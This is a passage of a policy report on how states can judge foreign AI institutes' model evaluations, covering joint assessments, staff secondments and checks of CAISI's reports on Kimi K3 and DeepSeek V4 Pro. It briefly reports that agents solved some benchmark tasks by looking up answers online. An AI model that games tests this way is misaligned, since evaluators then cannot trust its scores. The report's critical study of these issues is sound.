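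The choice of what to test also affects readers' impression of a model. The Decoder contrasts Kimi K3's weak cyber scores with its strong results on general benchmarks. It suggests that Moonshot trained the model on answers from Anthropic's Claude, which refuses advanced hacking requests and so would have supplied few examples of advanced hacking. A White House adviser has accused Moonshot of training on Claude's answers. The cyber results fit the accusation, but they would also fit other explanations, such as Moonshot caring more about programming.

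CAISI's own evaluation of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, had covered software engineering, science and mathematics as well as cyberattacks. If the institutes had tested Kimi K3 in all these areas, it would probably have looked closer to its American rivals. A ministry choosing a model for translation or office work can't learn much from the cyber results.

NIST updated the page on 12 August without listing the changes. The update did not alter the main scores, which match those The Decoder reported in July.

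### Is a verdict from two allies more credible?

The best argument for a joint assessment is that each institute has to put its name to the other's work. If CAISI had wanted to exaggerate Kimi K3's weaknesses, it would have needed British staff to overlook or go along with the exaggeration. Joint work also lets each institute read the other's logs, which is how the institutes in the Network's pilot found the mistakes behind Singapore's low mathematics score.

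The text credits every test of Kimi K3 to "UK AISI / CAISI", so it is unclear how much of this checking happened. AISI had used the simulated network in its own earlier study, while CAISI had used ExploitBench for GLM-5.2 and supplied the charts for the joint assessment. Each institute may therefore have run one of the two tests, much as they divided the work in 2024. If so, they agreed on the text without either repeating the other's test.

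Speed is the other argument for joint assessment. The joint results appeared a week after Kimi K3's release. According to NIST's dates, CAISI took 22 days to finish its solo assessment of GLM-5.2 and another nine to publish it. But that assessment was 21 pages long and covered far more, so the narrow scope of the Kimi K3 tests probably explains much of the difference. The speed was still valuable, because nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them.

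The main objection is that the two governments are allies and were testing a rival's model, so neither had an obvious reason to defend it. If they share a bias, adding a second institute does little to correct it. The finding that Kimi K3 was far behind suited an American government that wants to sell American models, and the finding about its safeguards suited those in Washington who want to restrict Chinese ones. Britain had less to gain directly, but it depended on American goodwill for early access to new models.

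By that standard, the 2024 finding about Claude's safeguards is more convincing than anything in the Kimi K3 assessment, because the 2024 finding went against the interests of one of the governments that published it. The American institute might not publish such a finding today, because its duties now include promoting American AI.

States outside the alliance had another reason to be wary. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) describes a week in which Washington and Beijing argued about whose models other countries should use. On 17 July, Xi Jinping offered to work with countries in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America through a new Chinese-backed body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. An official in one of those regions who read the joint assessment six days later could reasonably have seen it as part of that argument. Dismissing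 the results would still be a mistake, because ExploitBench is public and a sceptical government could ask a university to check the 32% figure.

### One report or two?

Whether or not two institutes share a bias, a state that relies on them loses information when they publish only a joint verdict. Suppose a model's true success rate at fraud is 40%, and one institute reports 34% while the other reports 40%. If they publish separately, officials can ask about the gap. If they settle on 37% for a joint report, the error is half the first institute's, but officials can't tell that the two results differed.

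Separate reports also have a drawback, because institutes that don't share logs will often disagree for trivial reasons. A state relying on the reports could spend weeks investigating a difference in results that arose only because the institutes set different limits on how much text the model could write.

In separate reports, CAISI and AISI each found GLM-5.2's cyber skills comparable to those of Opus 4.6. Britain and the United States were no less allied then than when they tested Kimi K3, but readers could see that both institutes had run tests and reached about the same answer. They can't see that in the Kimi K3 assessment.

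A joint report may also be easier to suppress. Suppose both institutes have tested a model and found something unwelcome, and each government would block publication three times in ten. The table shows how often at least some of the findings would be published.

| Arrangement | Governments decide independently | Governments always decide alike |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reports | 91% | 70% |
| Joint report that needs both to agree | 49% | 70% |

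If the two governments decide independently, separate reports both go unpublished only if both governments block them (0.3 × 0.3 = 9%), while a joint report is published only if both consent (0.7 × 0.7 = 49%). For close allies, the true figures probably fall between the two columns, so the choice of format matters less than it would for governments that often disagree.

This comparison assumes that each institute can access the model on its own. Before a closed model is released, the second institute may be able to access it only through joint work, and in that case a joint report is better than one from the home state alone.

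The institutes can avoid most of this trade-off by working together on the tests and publishing their own results. The 2024 reports came close to this. Each institute's figures appeared under its own name, and when the British withheld their biology findings, the Americans still published theirs. The main thing missing was a test that both had run. If the British had also tried o1 and Claude on the 40 American challenges, readers could have seen whether the disagreement came from the tasks or the testers. The Kimi K3 format was quicker but worse for relying states than the 2024 format.

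### Standing joint assessments

A former State Department official, writing in Just Security, wants close partners to routinely assess new models together. These assessments would build on the Network's work on methods and could include governments outside it, such as India, Israel, the Netherlands, Poland and Taiwan. The article estimates that $60 million a year would give CAISI enough capacity to regularly evaluate Chinese models, among other work.

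The proposal is part of a plan to restrict those models. NIST would turn the tests into voluntary standards for trustworthy models, and cloud companies and federal buyers would adopt them. The results could also support a Commerce Department rule that bars American firms from hosting some Chinese models. A stated advantage of involving allies is that Beijing would find it harder to dismiss the restrictions as American protectionism.

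The former official also predicts that no Chinese model would come close to meeting the standards. That may be right, at least for safeguards, where even Concordia's tests in Beijing put two American companies ahead. But the prediction means some supporters of the programme would know what result they wanted before testing began. Institutes in that position would need to be unusually open about their methods to persuade anyone who didn't already agree.

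A non-allied state that relies on foreign evaluators would still get regular results on Chinese models soon after release, instead of waiting months as it did for CAISI's findings on DeepSeek-R1. More institutes would also mean more chances to catch mistakes. Since many of the models would be open-weight, the state could have some of the results checked.

A state relying on the joint assessments would gain less protection from bias, because India and Taiwan have their own disputes with China and adding them would do little to balance an American tilt against Chinese models. India might be more useful in assessments of American models, where its interests differ more from Washington's. The proposed standards would apply to models from any country, but the call for more public testing is about Chinese ones, so a government that buys mostly American software would learn little from that testing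 about the models it uses.

Before trusting the programme, such a state could reasonably ask the partners to run the same tests on American models, name those models, and show which institute produced each result. It could also offer to score some of the transcripts itself, as Kenya did in the Network's third exercise.

Assessments by other pairs of institutes would help too, but good examples are hard to find. All three joint assessments of named models on UK AISI's list are with the American institute. In 2026 the British also signed a partnership with Australia's institute to share research and good practice, and issued a joint statement with Germany on working together to understand and manage risks. The Network's pilot also named its model, but US AISI, UK AISI and SG AISI meant it as practice in joint testing.

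A joint assessment would be most informative if the two institutes' governments wanted different answers. If Shanghai AI Laboratory had tested Kimi K3 alongside CAISI and both had reported a score of about 32%, a ministry in Indonesia or Brazil would have had much less reason to suspect either. Getting the two to work together would be difficult, but they wouldn't need to write a joint report. They could agree on the tasks and settings, run the tests separately and publish on the same day.

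## What can seconded staff learn, and whom do they serve?

Running a joint test takes more testers than many governments have. A government with only a few specialists could instead second one to a foreign institute. A secondee working alongside the testers can see things that never reach a published report. But the host institute decides what the secondee works on, and often what she may tell anyone at home.

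### What a secondee could see

In the invented fraud example, readers of the Northland institute's report saw only the success rates. A secondee working in the office would have seen the team spend two weeks on the Southland model's prompts and an afternoon on the Northland model's. She could also have read the raw logs, which record every prompt and reply, to check whether the Northland model was failing at fraud or running out of room for its answers.

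Outsiders rarely learn about abandoned tests because an institute's reports usually cover only finished ones. Teams often drop tests for good reasons, such as a faulty answer key, but a secondee would have a fair chance of knowing if a team had dropped one because the result embarrassed a company from the institute's home state.

She might also read rejected drafts and hear the arguments over wording. The public notice on GLM-5.2 was worded more softly than the full assessment, which readers can see only because both texts are public. If an institute publishes only one version, nobody outside it can tell whether an editor cut a sentence.

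A secondee would also know about some results before their release. A secondee among the testers at the American institute would have known, during the months when its findings on DeepSeek-R1 went unpublished, that the findings existed and roughly what they were. She might not have learned why they were delayed, because the people deciding what to do with them worked elsewhere.

### What the host can keep from her

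Security clearance is the first obstacle for seconded staff. A July 2026 job notice from the AI Security Institute (AISI), *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, requires SC clearance, a level of British vetting for people who handle secret material. Applicants should normally have lived in Britain for the past five years, which few officials arriving from abroad will have done. The notice covers only one job, and AISI says it may be able to hire people of any nationality. So a foreign secondee could probably work there, though perhaps not on the tests her government most wants to know about.

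Developers' contracts can also limit what seconded staff learn. In April 2024 the American and British institutes agreed to share information, subject to national laws "and contracts", according to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024). Those contracts presumably include the terms on which developers let institutes test unreleased models. A developer that gives AISI's staff access to such a model has not necessarily agreed to let a seconded Brazilian official observe the tests.

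Sometimes the host itself lacks access to a model. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes a letter from AISI, published in September 2026, about Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had told AISI that no organisation outside the United States had access to that model. A secondee in London would have learned that AISI didn't have access, but nothing about how the model behaved.

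The host can also give her harmless work, such as translating prompts or running public benchmarks. It may do this without trying to hide anything, because somebody has to do these jobs. Suppose an institute runs 40 evaluations during her stay, four of them biased towards the home state, and she works on five. If the institute assigned her projects at random, she would have a 43% chance of working on at least one of the biased four. If managers chose her projects to limit what she might see, the chance would be much lower.

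### Agreements without known placements

Several governments have promised staff exchanges between their AI institutes, or promised to consider them. In their memorandum of April 2024, the American and British institutes intended only to "explore personnel exchanges". The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* made this sound more definite by listing "expert personnel exchanges" among the ways the institutes would build shared capabilities. In September 2025, the two governments signed another memorandum (White House, *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and the United Kingdom). Its aims for CAISI and AISI included "exchanging talent between the Institutes", but it isn't legally binding and commits no money.

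Britain and Canada seem to have moved backwards on staff exchanges. The UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024) said they would put measures in place to facilitate secondments. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), which briefed the Canadian minister on his institute's foreign partnerships, covers joint testing and a $1 million research partnership with AISI, but no secondments. More than two years after the 2024 document, the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) describes the two countries as "exploring staff exchanges".

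Britain and Australia agreed in May 2026 to "open the door to staff exchanges", according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. But *New Singapore UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance*, from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, doesn't list exchanges among the areas of cooperation. The section on the two AI institutes in the Government of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025) with the United States doesn't mention them either.

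None of these governments appears to have announced that anyone has moved from one national AI institute to another, but a government might not publicise the posting of one official. According to AISI's job notice, benefits may differ for people who join by secondment, so AISI seems to accept secondees, but they could all come from British universities or ministries.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has gone further by advertising posts. The Commission's *Vacancy notice for a post of seconded national expert* (2024) offered an official from a member state one year in the AI Office. Another notice with the same title (2025) offered two years in the same directorate from spring 2026. The notices don't show that anyone took the jobs.

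### Weapons inspectors in Iraq

Evidence of what can go wrong has to come from other fields. The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) began inspecting Iraq in 1991 to find and destroy its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. Governments lent it most of its staff and went on paying them. As the Mail & Guardian puts it, this left the inspectors open to the charge that their first loyalty was to their own countries.

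The charge had some substance. The Institute for Public Accuracy quotes a 1999 Washington Post report, based on American officials and documents, that US intelligence services had infiltrated agents and eavesdropping equipment into the inspection teams for three years without UNSCOM's knowledge. Richard Butler, who led UNSCOM, had denied that it facilitated spying. Both accounts could be true if the Americans deceived him as well.

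Ake Sellstrom, a Swedish former inspector, also thought some of his colleagues had probably spied for their governments. The NZ Herald reports that he told Swedish television one made too many copies of documents and others visited their embassies at night. These are suspicions, but they show how easily a secondee's ordinary behaviour can look like spying.

The Americans in the Post's account were spying on Iraq's military, not checking whether UNSCOM was fair. A government could similarly misuse a secondment to an AI institute by having its employee collect unpublished software flaws or a company's secrets for its intelligence service. Host institutes therefore have good reason to restrict secondees even when the institutes have no findings to hide.

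In December 1999, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Under the new body's organisational plan (United Nations, 2000), the UN would employ and pay most of the staff. Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids UN staff to seek or accept instructions from any government, and forbids member states to try to influence them. Even specialists who joined only for particular inspections would get UN contracts. UNMOVIC would need special circumstances and its chairman's express approval to use experts it didn't pay.

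The mix of nationalities changed too. Hans Blix, the chairman, drew his team of 270 from 44 countries, about three times as many as UNSCOM had used, according to the Mail & Guardian. Americans made up 10% of the team, and only a quarter of its members had worked for UNSCOM. Blix also promised to dismiss anyone caught spying, so he evidently didn't think a UN contract guaranteed loyalty.

Because of the reform, governments could see much less of the inspectors' work. They could pass intelligence to UNMOVIC but expect none in return. Hansard (2002) records a British minister telling Parliament that seven UK nationals worked there full-time "as far as we are aware", and that the UN had no duty to tell the government whom it hired. The Mail & Guardian's count was 13, perhaps because it included part-time inspectors or came from a different date.

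In exchange for this loss, UN member states got a regular source of findings that didn't depend on any inspector's nationality. According to UNMOVIC's *Basic facts*, the chairman had to report to the Security Council every three months. AI institutes have no comparable duty to report to foreign governments. If a relying state agreed that its secondee would report nothing home, it would lose its private source of findings and gain no public source to replace it.

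### The EU's rules for national experts

The European Commission regularly borrows officials from national governments, and its terms are a plausible model for secondments between AI institutes. The Commission set them out in its *Commission Decision of 12.11.2008 laying down rules on the secondment* (2008), and they still applied in February 2026, according to its *SNE recruitment* (2026).

A seconded expert's employer keeps paying her salary and social security. The Commission adds an allowance, unless it has accepted her as a "cost-free" expert. *Adjustment of subsistence allowances for SNEs* (Silva Mendes, 2024) lists the allowance from January 2025 as €173.30 a day, plus up to €977.90 a month depending on how far the expert has moved. Over a full year, the daily payments come to about €63,000. A first posting lasts between six months and two years, and the usual maximum is four years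 in total.

A seconded staff member may not take instructions from her government, even though it pays her. She must act impartially and solely in the interests of the EU. Before she starts, she and her employer must confirm in writing that they know of no conflict of interest.

The sending government still has a good deal of influence over a seconded official. It can ask to end her secondment with three months' notice, or end it at once if its essential interests require it. It will probably also decide on her next job. An ambitious official can usually guess, without being told, which findings would please her ministry.

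An expert seconded to the EU may not disclose anything she learns at work without authorisation, unless it is already public. If she wants to publish something about the EU's work, she must tell her head of unit, who has 30 working days to object on the ground that it would seriously harm the EU's interests. Her duties of loyalty and discretion continue after she goes home. Some experts probably tell old colleagues more than these rules allow, but a government can't rely on this or admit to it.

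The rules also limit a secondee's influence on results. She assists Commission officials and can't hold a management post. Only the Commission can approve the results of her work and sign the resulting documents. A secondee to an AI institute on these terms could help run a test and argue about the report's wording, but she couldn't stop a misleading report or refuse to sign it.

Most states that depend on foreign evaluators couldn't use the EU's scheme as it stands. Experts normally have to be citizens of an EU country, one of four associated countries (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland), or a country that is negotiating to join the EU and has a staffing agreement with the Commission. The Commission can make exceptions, and Kenyan or Indonesian experts would need one.

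### How much a secondee helps against bias

Suppose a relying state's secondee is allowed to report what she sees, and she tells her government about Northland's two weeks and one afternoon. Her government can disregard the low fraud figure for the Northland model and buy a different model. But if it then warns its neighbours, they have only one official's word, passed on by a government with its own interests. She can't show them the logs, and Northland can say she misunderstood.

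Secondment may therefore reveal bias to the secondee's own government, but it can't prove bias to anyone else. If Northland's institute had published its prompts and staff hours, every neighbour could have checked them.

The secondee also brings the bias of her own government, which chooses whom to send, much as national federations chose the figure skating judges. A secondee from Southland might describe ordinary haste as favouritism, while one from Northland's ally Westland might not think the uneven effort worth reporting. Any secondee could also unintentionally affect the results, for instance by scoring answers according to her own country's laws, as Canada's scorer did in the Network's language tests.

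Outside staff can also improve the tests. A secondee who speaks Swahili may catch refusals that an automated scorer misses, and her presence may make colleagues more careful to treat models equally. A host that wanted to reassure other countries could take secondees from governments with opposing interests, since each secondee would have a reason to report what the others overlooked.

### How much she helps against silence

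A secondee from the relying state might learn of the power station flaws that Northland's institute kept quiet about. Under rules like the EU's, she couldn't tell her own government without permission, even though it would be paying her salary.

If a seconded staff member broke the rules, the host could end her secondment and would probably not accept a replacement. Breaking them might still be worthwhile once, for a serious threat, but it is a poor basis for routine monitoring.

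The secondee's silence is also hard to interpret. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that the host is withholding something important. If she would have a 40% chance of seeing it and is allowed to report it, hearing nothing from her lowers their estimate to 13%. If she isn't allowed to report it, her silence gives them no information, and the estimate stays at 20%.

Before seconding a staff member, a relying state could ask the host institute to let her tell one named official when it has finished a test but not released the results. She would keep the results and the developer's secrets to herself, and the host could still protect sensitive details, such as datasets on weapons. An honest institute might agree, but an institute that withholds findings for strategic reasons could also agree and then keep her away from the important tests.

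### Secondees, observers and international employees

A government could also send an observer, who watches tests and meetings without working for the institute. Or it could support an international body that employs its own testers, as UNMOVIC employed inspectors. The comparison below assumes that the secondee works under terms like the EU's and the international employee under terms like UNMOVIC's.

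| | Secondee | Observer | International employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the salary | own government | own government | the body |
| Who gives instructions | the host | own government | the body |
| What the person sees | the daily work of one team | what the host chooses to show | what the body has a right to examine |
| May the person report home? | only with permission | yes, within agreed limits | no |
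| Who gets the findings | one government, if anyone | one government | all the body's members |

An observer has simpler loyalties, because everyone knows whom she works for. But the host can prepare for her visits, and if she attends only the weekly meeting, she can easily miss an afternoon of uneven effort. Observers would be most useful at a few fixed points, such as the meetings to settle the test plan and approve the final text.

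An employee of an international body would be the most convincing to other countries, provided the body had to publish its findings or at least report them to all its members. She would be less useful to a government that wants its own private warning. The EU AI Office is the nearest existing example of such a body. It tests models and most of its work serves 27 countries, but a state outside the EU that relies on foreign evaluators has no say in it. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to embed in their companies would monitor developers rather than foreign institutes.

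### What it costs a small state

Salary is the easiest cost to estimate. AISI's job notice puts most offers between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, which is a rough guide to what people with these skills can earn in London. A poorer government may pay its own specialists much less, but would then probably have to top up a secondee's pay so that she could live in London.

Her absence from her home office is likely to hurt more. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that the AI Office's safety unit has over 40 people, so lending one out would remove at most about 2% of them. A government with four specialists would lose a quarter of the staff who can read everyone else's reports. It would have to send half its team to cover both the American and British institutes. The host might also offer her a permanent job.

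A secondee who returns home will have learned how to run serious evaluations, and for some governments that would justify the secondment even if she could report nothing. A few governments with similar interests could also share the cost of one secondee, but the host would have to agree to let her report to all of them.

For open-weight models, a small state would usually do better to keep its specialist at home, where she could repeat part of a foreign institute's test and publish what she found. A secondment offers more for closed models that only the foreign institute can test, but clearance and confidentiality rules are also most likely to cover those models. Before sending her, the state should get the host to say in writing which projects she will join and what she may report. If the host won't commit on either point, it is mainly offering training.

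## What does a published method let a relying state check?

A specialist who stays in her own country has to work with what the foreign institute publishes. She can read how it ran the test, rescore the model's answers, or rerun the test herself.

| Check | What the state needs | Bias it can reveal | Bias it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the method | the report and someone who knows the field | slanted wording, odd comparisons, missing caveats | anything the institute did but left out |
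| Re-scoring the answers | transcripts, marking rules, people to mark | lenient or harsh marking, answers cut short | answers the institute didn't release |
| Re-running the test | the model, tasks, code and computing power | wrong scores, uneven elicitation | a lopsided choice of tests |

In the invented fraud example, Northland's staff put far less work into prompts for their own country's model. If they write only that they adapted the prompts to each model, a careful reader will find nothing wrong. If they release the transcripts, she can see the final prompts and may notice that one set is crude. But she would have to run the Northland model with better prompts to learn that it succeeds at fraud 45% of the time, not 20%.

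Transcripts can also show how a model got its score. When CAISI staff read transcripts of their own tests, they found that agents had solved some Cybench hacking puzzles by looking up the answers online. On SWE-bench Verified, agents had internet access to install software, but this also let them look at newer versions of the code with the fault already fixed. An evaluator who checked only foreign models' transcripts for such shortcuts could lower those models' scores while justifying each deduction.

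### What evaluators are supposed to publish

*Best Practice* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, asks evaluators to document what they are measuring and why, the model's version and settings, who hosted it, and whether its safeguards were on. Each time they adjust a prompt, they should note what they changed, why, and what difference it made. They should also record the settings they tried and discarded. In Northland, those notes would probably have many more entries for the Southland model than for the other.

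The members also want testers to tune prompts on different tasks from the ones they report. As a rule of thumb, 70–80% of the tasks go to tuning and 20–30% to the final score. This prevents testers from tuning a favoured model's prompts to the exact questions that are scored. However, it leaves few tasks for scoring on a small benchmark. One of CAISI's mathematics sets has 58 problems, so only 12 to 17 would be left for the score.

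For a relying state, the main weakness of the guidance is that it requires evaluators to keep their full logs but not to share them. An institute can therefore comply fully and still leave outsiders with nothing to re-score.

The guidance is also limited to existing automated tests, mostly of capability. It leaves out red-teaming (deliberate attempts to get round a model's safeguards), agent tests, propensity tests (which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way), and advice on building new tests. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, the step that produces claims such as "eight months behind".

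For tests of agents, the members refer evaluators to several other documents, including NIST AI 800-2, voluntary guidance that CAISI wrote. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) invited comments on the initial public draft until 31 March. The Network was still citing that draft in July, and no later version seems to have appeared. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026) describes three parts, from setting objectives to reporting results.

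Relying states may be uneasy that NIST, one of the evaluators they most need to check, is writing the rules. In NIST's 2025 announcement about DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said that setting standards was one way his department would ensure American leadership in AI. Still, a rule that requires evaluators to show how they reached their results is useful regardless of who wrote it.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, also from July 2026, applies to more kinds of test. It recommends that evaluators disclose at least the test's purpose and method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. The limits should nearly always include a confidence interval. In the post's example, a model that gets 83 out of 100 questions right has a 95% interval of 74–89%, so a score of 87 doesn't show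 that a rival model is better.

On conflicts of interest, the post calls for evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer and their interests in the evaluation. A government institute could read this narrowly and declare only that it takes no money from the developer. A relying state would also want the institute to disclose whether its government hopes to sell or restrict the model.

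The Canadian institute suggests giving different levels of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments and evaluation networks, and to developers. A relying state would want to be in the trusted group, but the evaluator decides who belongs. Kenya, as a member of the Network, would have a stronger claim to inclusion than Brazil, which is not a member.

### Checking the report on DeepSeek V4 Pro

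CAISI's May 2026 report put V4 Pro eight months behind the American frontier. Relying states can use it to practise checking an evaluation, because the model's weights are open and seven of the nine benchmarks are public. They can start by reading the report closely, which takes little effort and reveals several problems.

CAISI contrasts its own estimate with DeepSeek's data, which it reads as putting the model only about two months behind. However, the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes DeepSeek's technical paper as putting V4 about three to six months behind the best models. Both accounts can be accurate, since CAISI inferred the two-month gap from DeepSeek's benchmark scores. But someone who read only CAISI's report would think the developer's and evaluator's estimates were six months apart, when their stated estimates differ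 by two to five.

CAISI also doesn't state in the May report whether the American models had their system-level safeguards on. In its July report on GLM-5.2, CAISI says those safeguards were off in its tests. The GPT-5.5 scores in that report match the May scores on all eight benchmarks the reports share, so CAISI probably reused the same runs. If so, readers in May were comparing V4 Pro with a version of GPT-5.5 that they couldn't buy. A university that repeated the hacking test on the public version might get a lower score because of refusals, and wouldn't know why.

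The most detailed criticism comes from Florian Brand, who writes about open models with Nathan Lambert. *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) attributes V4 Pro's large deficit to three benchmarks and points out a problem with each. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hacking puzzles, CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the puzzles and estimated its score from those. PortBench is private. On ARC-AGI-2, which tests abstract reasoning, CAISI combined the scores differently from the public leaderboards. CAISI had disclosed all three facts, two of them in notes under its results table.

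CAISI's table also lets readers check how much the three benchmarks matter. CAISI gives equal weight to each of five fields, and to each benchmark within a field. If the same rule applies to the nine benchmarks that V4 Pro took, the three disputed ones carry half the weight. Simple averages calculated in this way give:

| Benchmarks included | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| all nine | 83 | 71 | 63 |
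| without the disputed three | 89 | 85 | 84 |

V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by about 8 points with the disputed benchmarks and by less than 1 without them, so Brand is right that the verdict depends on them. That doesn't make the verdict wrong, because all three models score 90% or more on four of the other six benchmarks, which brings their averages closer together. An evaluator who dropped the disputed benchmarks would have few left that could separate strong models. Lambert agrees that the benchmarks are imperfect but thinks closed models are further ahead than Brand believes.

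Brand also objects that evaluators give every model the same simple tools, instead of the coding programs, such as Claude Code, that developers train their models to use. He says benchmarks set up this way lead to claims that applications can't yet be ported to another programming language, although a large one, Bun, already has been. His example doesn't fit PortBench, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%. But CAISI named its tools and token limits, so anyone can repeat SWE-bench Verified with different tools and see whether V4 Pro gains more than the American models do.

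Readers can't check CAISI's overall scale so easily. GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points means that its odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. If all the hacking puzzles were equally hard, V4 Pro's 32% would imply a score of 87% for GPT-5.5, but it scored 71%. The difference isn't necessarily an error, because the puzzles vary in difficulty and CAISI's method estimates the difficulty of each one. But to redo the calculation, a reader would need every model's result on every task, and the report gives only percentages for whole benchmarks. CAISI has promised a fuller account of the method.

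The report doesn't include transcripts, so a relying state can't re-score the answers. This is unfortunate for states with few resources, which could have scored a sample without running any tests.

### Re-running the tests

V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, so most states would have to rent chips like those CAISI used or send their questions to a company that hosts the model. CTF-Archive is a good test to rerun first, because CAISI gives no margin of error for its estimate of 32%. One attempt at each of the 285 puzzles would produce a score with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. At the prices and token limits CAISI lists, this should cost no more than about $2,000 through DeepSeek's own service, provided DeepSeek charges its lower rate for text the model rereads. The hosted version might behave differently from the downloaded one, so a surprising result would need a second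 check.

Outsiders can't re-run PortBench or the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2. CAISI describes both as uncontaminated, but says "semi-private" means some third parties may have seen the tasks. Developers of closed models could record the questions testers send them. According to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025), this is why ARC-AGI's organizers tested OpenAI's o3 model on a semi-private set instead of their fully hidden one.

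PortBench has the same problem. CAISI has to send the tasks to outside services to test the American models but not the Chinese ones, so OpenAI, Anthropic or a hosting company is more likely than DeepSeek to have seen them. Their contracts may well forbid them to keep anything, but a leak would probably favour the American models.

A relying state could write a substitute for PortBench and score it the same way, by counting how many hidden checks each rewritten program passes. The margins of error in the July report suggest that PortBench has at most about 85 tasks. With 30 similar tasks, a state could measure the gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 with a standard error of 12 points or less. CAISI found a gap of 34 points, so the state's test would probably detect the difference if it is that large on programs of this kind in general.

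### The cost comparison

CAISI also compared V4 Pro's running costs with those of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model left after CAISI excluded those that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

The choice is reasonable, because a buyer wants to compare models of similar ability. It also doesn't seem to have flattered American companies, since V4 Pro came out ahead. But CAISI doesn't define "significantly" or list the models it considered, so readers can't tell how close others came to qualifying, including the American open-weight models that a ministry with its own servers might prefer.

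CAISI counted costs only for tasks that both models solved, so a model whose failed attempts cost a lot looks cheaper than it is. The report also gives each model's prices but not the number of tokens each model used. V4 Pro costs more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini for new input, about a fifth as much for repeated input, and somewhat less for output.

Suppose a model writes 50,000 tokens, reads 200,000 new ones and rereads a million. V4 Pro would cost 54 cents and GPT-5.4 mini 45 cents. If the model writes the same amount but reads 50,000 new tokens and rereads two million, V4 Pro would cost 29 cents and GPT-5.4 mini 41 cents. So V4 Pro might be more expensive for a ministry that summarises new documents but cheaper for one that runs long programming jobs. With token counts, each ministry could work out its own cost.

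### Closed models before release

Very little of this is possible when an institute tests a closed model before release. Outsiders can't get the model, and even the official testers may have it only briefly. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI and another evaluator, Apollo, had access to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week.

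Once the model is on sale, a relying state can pay to test it. But the product may have filters and usage limits that the official testers didn't face. If the state gets a lower score on a hacking test than the institute reported, the filters may be the reason, or the institute may have exaggerated. The state can't tell which without access to the unfiltered version.

The model on sale may not be the one the institute tested. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a model that does well in a safety test may be less useful to customers, so a developer has a reason to submit one version and sell another. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would reveal nothing about how the model works. A relying state could then check whether it had the tested version, as long as the developer labelled its models honestly. Charnock and colleagues want outsiders to keep access to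 old versions after the developer replaces them, because otherwise nobody can repeat the original test.

### Results that never appear

A state can re-run every published test and still get a misleading picture. Suppose that a Northland model and a Southland model are equally good on average over 20 benchmarks, but that one of them typically leads by about 5 points on any single benchmark. Northland's institute runs all 20 and publishes only the nine that look best for the Northland model, which show it ahead by about 4 points on average. Every published score is correct, so the state can repeat all nine tests and get the same results, but it can't tell from the published method that the institute ran eleven others.

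Preregistration would make this harder. An evaluator that preregisters a test writes down what it will measure, and how, before it collects any results. The Network's guidance calls this best practice, but an institute could satisfy the guidance's definition with a plan that staff draft and approve in private. CAISI states that it committed to its benchmarks for V4 Pro in advance and didn't choose them by their results. Its report doesn't cite a dated plan, so readers have to take CAISI's word for this.

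Even an honest commitment of this kind has limits. CAISI had already tested several Chinese models, so it must have had some idea which kinds of benchmark they did badly on. It also changed the selection soon afterwards, and by July it had dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points, and added ExploitBench. Dropping a test on which a Chinese model did badly hardly suggests bias against China, but the July report doesn't explain the change. A public plan would have been an obvious place to explain it.

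An institute that wants to keep its plan secret for a while can publish a hash of it, a short code calculated from the file. Changing the file changes the code, so when the institute later releases the plan, anyone can confirm that it is the original. CAISI could do the same for PortBench by publishing a hash of the tasks now and the tasks themselves once they are too easy to be useful. Outsiders could then check that CAISI hadn't altered the tasks in the meantime.

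If the plan lists 20 benchmarks and the report covers nine, officials can ask about the other 11. The omissions may be innocent. CAISI, for example, left ARC-AGI-2 out of its cost comparison because its run of GPT-5.4 mini had technical problems. But officials can't use a plan to discover a test that the institute never listed. If Northland's intelligence service asked the institute to search for flaws in power stations, the institute would probably keep that work off any public list.

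### Checking a test that has to stay secret

Some tests have to stay secret, either to avoid helping attackers or to stop developers from training on the questions. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada thinks evaluators would have to withhold a large proportion of a test set to substantially reduce the risk of such training, because a developer can use the published questions to generate similar ones.

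For dangerous datasets, the Canadian institute recommends publishing how the staff made and checked the questions, along with a general description and perhaps some invented examples. Readers can use this to judge the method, but they can't re-score the answers or re-run the test.

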